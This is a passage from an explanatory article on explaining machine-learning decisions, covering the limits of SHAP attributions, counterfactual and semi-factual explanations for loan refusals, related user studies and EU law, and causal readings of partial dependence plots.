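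If a test detects behaviour 1 at least 90% of the time, it is right at most 10% of the time for some model with behaviour 0. Someone who ignores the explanation and randomly answers "1" 90% of the time does equally well.

### How the proof works

The idea is to leave the model alone near the case and alter it far away until the contribution takes whatever value we want. Two models that ignore x1 and x3 are enough to show this. Let x2 be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let the case have x2 = −0.4, and let the neighbourhood run from −0.6 to −0.2:

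| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction inside the neighbourhood | 5·x2 | −5·x2 − 4 |
| Prediction outside it | c | c |
| Prediction for the case | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of a small increase in x2 | rises | falls |

The neighbourhood contains 20% of the population, and both models predict −2 on average within it. The average prediction overall is therefore 0.2 · (−2) + 0.8·c, and completeness gives x2 a contribution of

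−2 − (−0.4 + 0.8·c) = −1.6 − 0.8·c.

The contribution is −1 for both models when c = −0.75 and +3 for both when c = −5.75. Other values of c can produce any other contribution, and the choice of c doesn't affect either model's predictions near the case. A neural network would need steep slopes instead of jumps at the edges, which would require only a small adjustment to c.

P and Q have identical contributions, so a test that uses only contributions must return "rises" with the same probability p for both. It is then correct for P with probability p and for Q with probability 1 − p. Its worst-case sensitivity is therefore at most p and its worst-case specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

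The same problem arises with functions much simpler than the contrived-looking models in this argument. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that, for polynomials, the sign of a contribution can give the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. The proof sets the mean of the baseline to zero and obtains an error rate of at least 28.58%. That can be better than guessing, but advice based on the sign would still mislead an applicant more than a quarter of the time.

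### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets of tables and images, and examined predictions for 20 test cases. They considered changes within 10% of an attribute's range. The two tasks were to choose the direction in which to change an attribute and to spot attributes that had no effect on the prediction within those limits.

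In the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The experiments also covered LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of a case. The theorem doesn't apply to these three because their outputs needn't add up to the difference from a baseline. Gradients describe exactly how the prediction changes very close to the case, which helps if the model is smooth. They are useless for tree ensembles, for the reason given earlier.

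Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared contributions with the effects of actual changes inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into 32,768 numerical features, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise positive and negative film reviews from these features. They computed the features' contributions to the probes' predictions. Then they nudged 116 of the features inside GPT-2 one at a time and measured how this changed how likely the model was to predict the word "wonderful" rather than "awful".

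| Measure | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Neither of SHAP's correlations with direction differed reliably from zero. The linear probe's weights, which are its slopes, indicated direction much better. This fits the distinction between contributions and sensitivity, but part of the result was nearly inevitable because the SHAP figures are averages over many sentences. In a linear model, positive and negative distances from the mean cancel in such an average, leaving little but sampling noise.

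For single sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off instead of nudging them. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP's correlation with direction was still weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The test is also indirect, because it compares contributions that describe the probes with effects in GPT-2. A perfect explanation of a probe could therefore score badly if the probe and GPT-2 used a feature differently.

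In the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but all three agreed poorly with the measured effects. Methods that make the same kind of comparison with a baseline can easily agree and all be wrong about what a change would do, so checking one against another may not reveal the error.

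### Is this a fair test?

The theorem requires a rich family of models, so it does not apply to simple families. If we know that a model is linear, its behaviour near the case determines its behaviour everywhere, so nobody can alter the distant part separately. A reader who also knows the case's values and the averages can then recover an attribute's coefficient from its contribution, unless the attribute is exactly at its average. Knowing about other constraints on the model also helps. For example, if an applicant knows that a bank has forced its model never to lower a score when income rises, the applicant knows the direction of income's effect without using SHAP.

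Neural networks are clearly rich enough. Those with the common ReLU activation divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a separate linear formula in each. Tree ensembles with enough splits are also very flexible. A trained model is unlikely to be as awkward as P or Q, but someone who sees only the contributions can't check whether it is.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) defends SHAP by arguing that it was never meant to measure sensitivity. It treats an attribute's contribution as a height relative to the average and calls gradient-like tests of SHAP "ill-posed". One example is cos(2π·x1) + sin(2π·x2), with both attributes spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x1 = ¼, the contribution of x1 is zero because the cosine is at its average height. The cosine is also steepest there, so a zero contribution at one point does not mean that the function ignores x1.

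This describes SHAP correctly and agrees with the theorem. A contribution correctly describes how an attribute helped to make this prediction differ from the average, and someone who wants to know that has no reason to stop using contributions. The problem is that people are given contributions when they have asked what to change.

*InstaSHAP* adds that SHAP can pass all the tests if we compute it at every point along the attribute's range instead of only at the case. In an additive model, the attribute's own contribution then traces its response curve. If the model has interactions, we also need the other attributes' contributions. For example, in the version of the small model with a slope of −20, x2's contribution along Case A's curve is −1.25·x2, which falls as x2 rises, and x3's contribution is 6.25·x2. Only their sum, 5·x2, matches the curve. But by completeness, that sum is the prediction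 minus the baseline, and we can get the prediction directly by running the model. Computing SHAP at each point takes many more runs and adds no information about the curve.

### Choosing a closer baseline

If the problem comes from comparing the case with distant cases, one response is to compare it with nearby ones instead. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which draws its reference cases from near the case being explained. *VARSHAP* (2025) also attributes SHAP's failure to capture local behaviour to its dependence on the whole population.

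The theorem does not apply to a baseline that lies entirely inside the neighbourhood, because the model's distant behaviour no longer enters the calculation. But the contributions still measure differences in score from the baseline average, not slopes. If Case A's neighbours all have x3 above 0 and their x2 values average −0.4, the contribution of x2 is 5 · (−0.4 + 0.4) = 0, even though the slope is 5. *VARSHAP* measures variance instead, which would show that x2 matters. But negating the function leaves the variance unchanged, so it can't show which direction raises the score.

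Another option is to choose a baseline that matches the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and Long, 2021) uses counterfactual cases as the baseline, so the contributions describe what separates a declined applicant from nearby approved ones. On public data sets with tree ensembles, this approach beat existing methods on the paper's own measure of how well contributions guide changes to the inputs.

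*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) goes further and breaks down the result of a what-if query, which is the difference in score between the original case and one specific altered case. Interactions make this difficult. For the two changes to Case A that cancelled earlier (x2 to 0.4 and x3 to −0.5), ordinary Shapley values give both a contribution of 0, although either change alone raises the score by 4. *Aumann-SHAP* therefore reports the interactions as separate amounts and uses the model's behaviour between the two cases to divide them.

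### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether the prediction would rise or fall with an applicant's income, we can draw many values slightly above the present income and many slightly below, run the model on each, and compare the average predictions for the two groups. This needs no baseline population and no assumption that the model is simple.

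Simulating changes to the inputs can take many runs of the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* estimates about 20,000 for a case with ten attributes. That is trivial for most models of tabular data, but it could take a lot of compute for a large model, or a lot of money for one that charges for each query. An image with thousands of pixels would need far more runs if each pixel counted as an attribute. The number also depends on the question. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. No finite number of runs can show that an attribute has no effect at all, because the prediction could have a narrow spike between the sampled values.

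Many of the people who receive explanations can't run the model, so the provider has to do it for them. Günther and colleagues propose adding the results to the SHAP plot. For the patient and each of the 50 most similar patients, their software varies age alone and records how the prediction changes. The plot shows the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as a rough response curve for these patients. For the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the lines are far apart, so the doctor shouldn't read the plot that way.

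## Finding a change that alters the decision

Running the model on altered cases shows what each alteration does, but a declined applicant who wants to know what would have got her approved may not know which alterations to try. A counterfactual explanation gives her an altered case, close to her own, that the same model approves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses someone with an annual income of £30,000 but would have made the loan at £45,000. All other attributes keep their values, so the statement answers the model question.

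Feature contributions don't show which changes to the inputs would alter a decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a credit refusal in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. The applicant can't tell from the weights whether changing one of them would be enough, whether she would have to change both, or whether she would be refused even then.

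### The formula

Write x for the original case, x′ for the altered one, y′ for the score we want and d(x, x′) for the distance between the two cases. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′).

The squared term measures how far the new score is from the target, and d measures how far the case has moved. The positive number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice, we fix λ, find the best x′, check its score, then raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to the target. This resembles training, except that we change the case instead of the model's weights.

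For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over all attributes k.

MAD_k, the *median absolute deviation* of attribute k, is the median distance between people's values and the attribute's median. Dividing by it makes a £5,000 change in income count as a smaller change when incomes vary widely than when they don't. A few extreme incomes affect it less than they would affect a standard deviation.

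In the small model, every attribute is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the median is 0 and each MAD is 0.5. With a target of 1, the formula moves only Case A's x2, and the score it reaches is 1 − 0.2/λ:

| λ | New x2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.1996 | 0.998 |

The score approaches 1 but stays below it, so the model would decline every case in the table. An analyst who needs an approval should aim for a score slightly above the threshold.

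The squared term also penalises scores above the target. If x3 moves just below 0, Case A scores 2 and the model approves it, but the formula treats this as missing the target by 1. That makes sense for someone who wants a particular score. If only the decision matters, a term that penalises only scores below the threshold is better.

### Several answers, and which one is closest

With that change to the formula, these are the main candidates for Case A:

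| Change | Score | Decision | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x2 from −0.4 to 0.2 | 1 | approve | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |
| x3 from 0.5 to just below 0 | 2 | approve | just over 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| both of these | −1 | decline | just over 2.2 |
| x1 from 0 to its maximum of 1 | −1.8 | decline | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

Changing x1 alone can't work, because x1 would have to be 15. Changing it together with x2 can help a little, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.16 also give a score of 1. There are infinitely many such combinations, so a counterfactual explanation of a decision is always one of many.

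The third row combines the changes from the first two, and the model still declines the application because x2 and x3 interact. Someone given the first two rows as a list of tips might follow both to be safe and be declined again. Each counterfactual assumes that everything it doesn't mention stays as it was, so two valid counterfactuals are alternatives and may not work together.

By this distance, moving x3 is the closest change. Now suppose a second bank uses the same model for the same applicant, but its customers differ less in x3, with a MAD of 0.4. The distance for moving x3 is then 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, and raising x2 becomes the closest change. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the closest change then depends on the units. If the bank recorded x3 in hundredths, the same move would count as 50 instead of 0.5.

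The answer also depends on whether we add up absolute or squared changes. If x3 stays at 0.5, Case A needs 3 more points. With absolute changes, moving x2 alone gives the smallest total, since a unit of x2 adds 25 times as many points as a unit of x1. With squared changes, the smallest total comes from raising x2 by 0.599 and x1 by 0.024. Tiny changes add very little to the total once squared, so the answer spreads over every attribute that has any effect, which could mean 40 adjustments if there are 40 attributes.

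Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. Then they asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average result. One student with a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48 was above average, so the answer had to be a worse record:

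| Distance | Grade average | LSAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| squared changes, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| absolute changes divided by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer is nonsense, since nobody has a negative grade average. It came out as closest because grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them is numerically small.

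### Requirements besides closeness

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) compares more than 50 technical papers and records which requirements each method can handle. *Sparsity* means changing few attributes. *Plausibility* excludes impossible values and, in stricter versions, inputs unlike those in the data. *Actionability* rules out changes that a person can't make, such as becoming younger, and can allow a level of education to rise but not fall. *Diversity* means giving several answers that differ from one another. Adding any requirement except diversity, which applies to a set of answers, either leaves the closest answer at the same distance from the original input or moves it further away.

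The law school data show why plausibility needs explicit rules. They record race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This made each value valid on its own, but the combination might still be one that no real student has.

Restricting counterfactuals to actionable changes is useful for advice but can hide what an applicant most needs to know. For the black students in these examples, the closest counterfactual changed both their race and their exam score. One student would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had an LSAT score of 33.5, which shows that the network's output depends on race. If the search had held race fixed because nobody can change it, the student would have received only a target exam score,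 with no sign that race mattered. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

Wachter and colleagues get diverse answers by starting the search from different random points and keeping the different solutions it finds. An applicant can then pick the one that suits her, provided she knows not to mix changes from different solutions.

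### How to search

Most methods in the survey by Karimi and colleagues fall into a few families, which differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

**Gradient search** calculates the slope of the whole formula in each attribute, takes a small step in the direction that lowers its value, and repeats. It is fast and suits neural networks, but it can stop at an answer that is only the best nearby, and it can't find changes that lie beyond a flat stretch. Case A's curve for x3 is flat on both sides of the jump, so a search starting there will find the change in x2 and miss the closer one in x3. Tree ensembles are flat nearly everywhere, so gradient search needs a smoothed substitute for the model.

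**Integer programming** rewrites the model as a set of linear conditions, some with variables that can only be whole numbers, such as 1 if a case goes left at a split and 0 if it goes right. A solver then finds the closest approved case and proves that no closer one exists. The small model needs only one whole-number variable, which records which side of x3 = 0 the case is on. The closest approved case is 1.2 away on the upper side and just over 1 away on the lower side, so the solver returns the one on the lower side. The method requires access to the model's full internals and can be slow for large models. Some methods use logic solvers in a similar way.

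**Genetic search** needs only the ability to run the model. It starts with a population of altered cases and keeps those that do best at changing the decision while staying close to the original case. It then mixes their values, adds random changes, and repeats. It works with any model and any kind of attribute, but it can't prove that the case it finds is the closest one that changes the decision.

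The simplest method is to search the data for the **nearest real case** that the model approves. At least one person has had that combination of values, so it is possible. But that person may differ from the applicant in a dozen ways, and showing her the record could breach that person's privacy.

A search can also fail to find a valid counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used a method that steers towards typical cases of the desired class. It found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms in a test set and 25 of 60 heart patients, so a bank that has to explain every refusal couldn't rely on it alone.

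Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of attributes whose removal changes the decision, where removing only some of them would not. "Removing" an attribute usually means replacing its value with a default, such as the average. This definition doesn't require a measure of distance. They found three such explanations for one credit refusal: the loan amount, the annual income, and a pair of credit-score attributes.

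For Case A, this approach finds no change that alters the decision. Replacing x2 by its average of 0 gives a score of 0, replacing x3 gives −2, and replacing both gives 0, so the model declines all three versions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues expect this, because their definition suits decisions that a system makes only when it has evidence for them, such as flagging a card payment as possible fraud. The small model declines a case whose inputs are all average, so declining is the default and there is no particular evidence to remove.

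### Adversarial examples

People who attack image classifiers solve nearly the same problem. They make *adversarial examples*, which are images changed enough for the classifier to put them in a different class, but so slightly that a person may not notice. Wachter and colleagues call the search for the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name", and the same algorithms work for both.

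Attacks and counterfactuals differ in what counts as a small change. Attacks typically change very many pixels by tiny amounts, while a sparse counterfactual changes only a few inputs. The altered images also seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they are little help in finding what separates the real members of two classes. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should describe a world that is possible as well as close, and that nobody yet knew how to ensure this reliably for images.

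An adversarial example also involves an error, because the picture still shows a dog and the classifier labels it as something else. A counterfactual need not involve one, because the applicant who earns £45,000 may really be a better risk. A search can't distinguish the two without information about the world. If a loan model changes its decision when 40 attributes each change very slightly, that result correctly answers the model question. It is worthless as advice, but an auditor would certainly want to see it.

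### How far a value can move without changing anything

A *semi-factual* is an altered case that gets the same decision as the original. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a customer a $70,000 loan. A counterfactual might be that the bank would have lent her $68,000. A semi-factual, for a different imagined bank, might be that it would have refused her even if she had asked for only $10,000. Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change that alters the decision, while semi-factual methods look for the largest change, preferably in a single attribute, that leaves it the same.

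The model would still decline Case A if x1 were 1, if x2 were 0.19, or if x3 were 0. The first of these semi-factuals is the most useful, because the applicant learns from it that she needn't bother with x1, which she couldn't learn from a counterfactual that changes x2 or x3.

Semi-factuals can also be good news. In another of Aryal and Keane's examples, a man with a credit score of 550 gets a $20,000 loan and learns that he could have borrowed $65,000. They argue that such a statement makes people wonder what else is driving the decision, so their method adds a second attribute, here the credit score, whose contribution grows as the loan amount rises. Participants in their user study preferred these longer explanations. But because the addition is based on contributions, it doesn't show what would happen if the credit score changed.

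A semi-factual applies only to the value stated in it. If the model approves loans of $20,000 and $65,000, it will probably approve $40,000 too, but it might not if its output varies erratically with the loan amount. Whoever issues the semi-factual should check the values in between.

### Do people want the closest change?

Everything so far assumes that a smaller distance makes a better explanation. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 online workers. Each worker saw 20 declined loan applications and, for each, picked the more acceptable of two possible changes. The attributes were income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested. On average, people chose the change with the smaller plain distance in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

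The researchers used only pairs in which plain distance disagreed with a second measure, which weighted each attribute by how hard they thought it was to change. The figure of about 64% therefore shows that plain distance did better than the researchers' guesses, not that the closest change suits about 64% of applicants. One participant, for instance, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than asked for a smaller loan, a preference the weights didn't reflect.

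In a second study, 41 people made 25 such choices, which Choudhury and colleagues used to estimate each person's weights. In a later session, the participants chose between a change that was closer by plain distance and one that was closer by their own weights. They chose the second in 80.2% of cases, which is much stronger evidence against using one distance for everybody.

People also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One person wouldn't consider any advice that required a credit score above 780, since that would take years of on-time payments. Another put the limit for a realistic raise at 20%, because anything more would mean changing jobs. A model that applied these limits first and then the personal weights predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4%), but Choudhury and colleagues had built it from the same study, so the model needs testing on new people. All the choices were also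 hypothetical.

Liedeker and colleagues collected ratings instead of choices, asking 167 people about 85 counterfactuals for three models. The models judged whether mushrooms were edible, how obese a person was, and whether a patient had heart disease. People rated how understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying each explanation was, and whether the model seemed accurate. The researchers compared these ratings with seven standard measures, including distance and the number of changed attributes. Across all the explanations, only one measure clearly correlated with the combined rating, at 0.31. It compares how close the altered case is to real cases of its new class with how close it is to real cases of other classes. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

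Within single data sets, some correlations were stronger, but they differed in direction between data sets, so a measure that works for one task can mislead in another. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before calculating the correlations, the preferences were the other way round.

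With only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only large effects. It also used a single search method and didn't test whether anyone could act on the changes, a question that makes little sense for the mushroom data. The study is decent evidence that the usual measures are poor stand-ins for people's opinions, but it provides little evidence about which advice a loan applicant would want. Whether an explanation helps people predict the model is a separate question.

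### What the lender decides for the applicant

Two years after the original proposal, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) made a thorough case against taking these explanations at face value in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. One objection concerns how the distance between inputs is measured. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while another's might make it $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to get a raise or wait another year.

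They also object that people change their attributes by taking actions, and one action can change several attributes. An applicant who needs a higher income may take a new job, which resets her length of employment. If the model uses that too, she may still be declined despite the higher income. Length of employment wasn't in the explanation, so she had no reason to protect it. If she instead waits for a raise in her current job, both attributes improve, and a smaller raise might be enough. The next section discusses whether following such advice leaves people better off.

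Some advice fails even when nothing else changes. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in their job could end up worse off by staying too long. Loans also differ in their interest rates. The smallest change that would get an applicant a high-interest loan may not help them get a low-interest one, and they may never learn that the low-interest loan was possible.

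The lender has to make these choices, usually without the applicant knowing about them. Barocas and colleagues worry that it could choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate. Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to give advice that fits her life, and most people would rather not give a bank that information.

The lender can offer a varied set of counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, or give her a tool for trying out changes herself. It can also ask what she is willing to change. People readily stated such limits to Choudhury and colleagues, which suggests that asking needn't take long. Barocas and colleagues think these are the most promising options, but point out that each reveals more about the model. With enough answers, someone could reconstruct it, so lenders who fear copying or gaming will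 resist. Barocas and colleagues would like the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

Wachter and colleagues answer the complaint that attributes don't change one at a time by pointing out that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people spot mistakes in their records. Suppose the bank has an applicant's income down as £30,000 and she earns £45,000. Unlike a career move, correcting the entry changes nothing else about her, so the counterfactual gives exactly the right answer. The objections are therefore strongest against counterfactuals used as advice, and much weaker against those used to challenge a decision.

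### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions an explanation of a decision only in a non-binding recital, and Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation created no enforceable right to one. They proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had been involved. This would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and the organisation wouldn't have to disclose its model.

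The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since interpreted the text more broadly than they did. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

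That last suggestion is close to the 2017 proposal, but it doesn't require a counterfactual, let alone the closest one. Someone can also learn from a response curve or a semi-factual how much different data would have mattered. If a company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

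Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the right also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help, whereas the GDPR's article on automated decisions covers only decisions made without a human.

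Formally, this right has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that summer postponed many of the Act's rules, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change. The amended text, as reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions.

Its practical effect is less certain. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems now apply to Annex III uses, including credit scoring, only from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until then. Systems in use before that date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. For now, someone in the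 EU whose loan application a model has rejected probably has a stronger case under the GDPR and the 2025 judgment.

In the United States, credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and in practice they give no more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance that suggests picking the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. Like a feature's contribution, this method compares the applicant with a baseline. The notice also needn't give a direction, so a lender can list "length of residence" even if the applicant can't tell whether hers was too short or too long.

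## Changing the model's output and changing the world

When a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £15,000 more income, it is describing its model, but she will probably take the statement as a forecast. The forecast is reliable only if the rest of her application stays the same when her income rises and the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. Even if the bank then approves her, she may be no more likely to repay than before.

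### Patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the longer history of the asthma model mentioned at the start. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, by a wide margin in one data set. But another method produced a readable rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

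The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk. People with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help earlier, and they also get aggressive treatment, often in intensive care.

The low predictions were therefore right for patients who would get the same care as earlier patients. If a hospital had used them to decide whom to admit, it would have sent home people whose risk was low only because hospitals admitted such patients.

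The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it. They assumed the networks had learned the same pattern, and worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with a few pairwise interactions on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. None of the 46 attributes recorded intensive care, so no what-if query could have shown what would happen to patients without it.

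They suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The new value would have to come from medical judgment, because the data mostly show how asthma patients do when they get aggressive care. Dropping the asthma column and retraining might not be enough, since the model could learn part of the same effect from correlated attributes such as wheezing.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs fixing before anyone bases treatment on it. Insurers want to know how patients will do under the usual care, which is what the model predicts.

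### Income and savings

The asthma model went wrong because of something missing from its inputs. What-if answers can also mislead when everything relevant is among the inputs, because the inputs affect one another. Suppose a bank calculates

score = 2·income + 3·savings

and approves applicants who score at least 14. Suppose also that each extra unit of income leads people to save 0.5 units more. An applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, and asks what would happen if her income rose to 5.

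| | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 4 | 1 | 11 | decline |
| Income rises, savings fixed | 5 | 1 | 13 | decline |
| Income rises, savings respond | 5 | 1.5 | 14.5 | approve |

With savings fixed, the extra unit of income adds 2 to her score. If savings change in response, it adds 2 + 3 · 0.5 = 3.5. Both results are correct for this model, but an ordinary what-if tool gives the first, and the applicant probably wants the second.

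To get the second number, we need to know how much a raise *causes* people to save, and data on people's incomes and savings may not show this. For example, older people have had more time to build up both. If age explains much of the correlation, and a raise adds only 0.2 to savings, her score would rise by 2.6 and the bank would still decline her.

We can't tell from either number whether she would be more likely to repay. Income may have a weight of 2 because well-paid jobs tend to be secure, and people with secure jobs repay their loans. A raise in an insecure job would add just as much to her score without making the job more secure. If she borrowed one unit from her brother and put it in her savings account, her score would rise by 3, to exactly 14, even though she would have taken on another debt.

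### When partial dependence has a causal reading

Under some conditions, we can learn about the real outcome from a curve computed on the model. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence. The formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, published in 1993 for a different purpose:

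E[ Y | do(X_j = v) ] = Σ E[ Y | X_j = v, X_C = c ] · P(X_C = c), summed over all values c.

The left side is the average outcome if we set attribute j to v for everybody. The "do" distinguishes this from observing people who already have the value v. The first factor on the right is the average outcome among people with the given values, which a well-trained model approximates. If we replace that factor with f, we get the partial dependence at v.

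Pearl's formula is valid only if the other attributes, X_C, satisfy the *back-door condition*. To check it, we draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the loan example, arrows run from income to savings, from income to repayment, and from savings to repayment. The condition has two parts:

1. None of the other attributes is an effect of attribute j, whether direct or indirect.
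2. The other attributes block every *back-door path* between attribute j and the outcome. This is a path that starts with an arrow pointing into attribute j. It may run along later arrows in either direction.

Take savings as attribute j. People with higher incomes save more and also find it easier to repay, so savers would repay more often even if savings themselves made no difference. In the diagram, this is the back-door path

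savings ← income → repayment.

Comparing people with the same income blocks the path between savings and repayment that runs through income. Pearl's formula does this by comparing different levels of savings within each level of income, then averaging over incomes. It can't hold fixed a common cause that the data don't contain, so the path through that cause stays open. If family wealth leads to both higher savings and easier repayment, and the bank doesn't record it, the curve for savings will include some of the effect of family wealth.

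Holding more attributes fixed isn't always safer. Suppose a college admits people with either high grades or rich parents. Among its students, those with low grades will tend to have rich parents, even if grades and wealth are unrelated in the population. Admission is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on a path point into. A path through a collider is blocked unless we hold the collider or one of its effects fixed. Zhao and Hastie draw a diagram in which one variable is both a common cause that we have to hold fixed and a collider on another path. Fixing it blocks the path on which it is a common cause but opens the other, so we have to fix another variable too.

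If the diagram for the loan example is complete and f predicts repayment well, the partial dependence curve for savings shows the causal effect of savings on repayment. The same model's curve for income does not show income's full effect, because savings are an effect of income, which violates the first part of the condition.

Ordinary prediction models will find this condition hard to meet, because X_C consists of every other input, and whoever chose the inputs was probably trying to predict well rather than to satisfy it. Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading requires a good model and enough subject knowledge to defend the diagram, and that it should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed study.

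Zhao and Hastie try this on the Boston housing data, where one attribute is air pollution. Pollution plausibly doesn't cause the other attributes, such as crime or the number of rooms. If these also block all the back-door paths, partial dependence shows the effect of pollution on house prices. For three kinds of tree ensemble, predicted prices hardly change until pollution reaches about 0.67 on the data's scale, where they drop. Zhao and Hastie don't conclude that pollution causes the drop, since an unrecorded common cause could also produce it.

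Houses further from the city's employment centres cost more on average, but the response curves for distance mostly fall. Distance probably affects many other attributes, including crime, so the curves leave out its effects on price through those attributes. They suggest that people would pay more to live closer in if the neighbourhoods were otherwise the same. This preference matters mainly very near the centre.

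In another example, three algorithms gave conflicting estimates of whether a car's acceleration time slightly raises or lowers its fuel economy. When an effect is this small, the choice of algorithm can determine its apparent direction even if the diagram is right.

### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, published in 2024, keep the prediction model as it is and add a second model that describes how the attributes affect one another. To draw a curve, they do the following for each case and each value on the grid:

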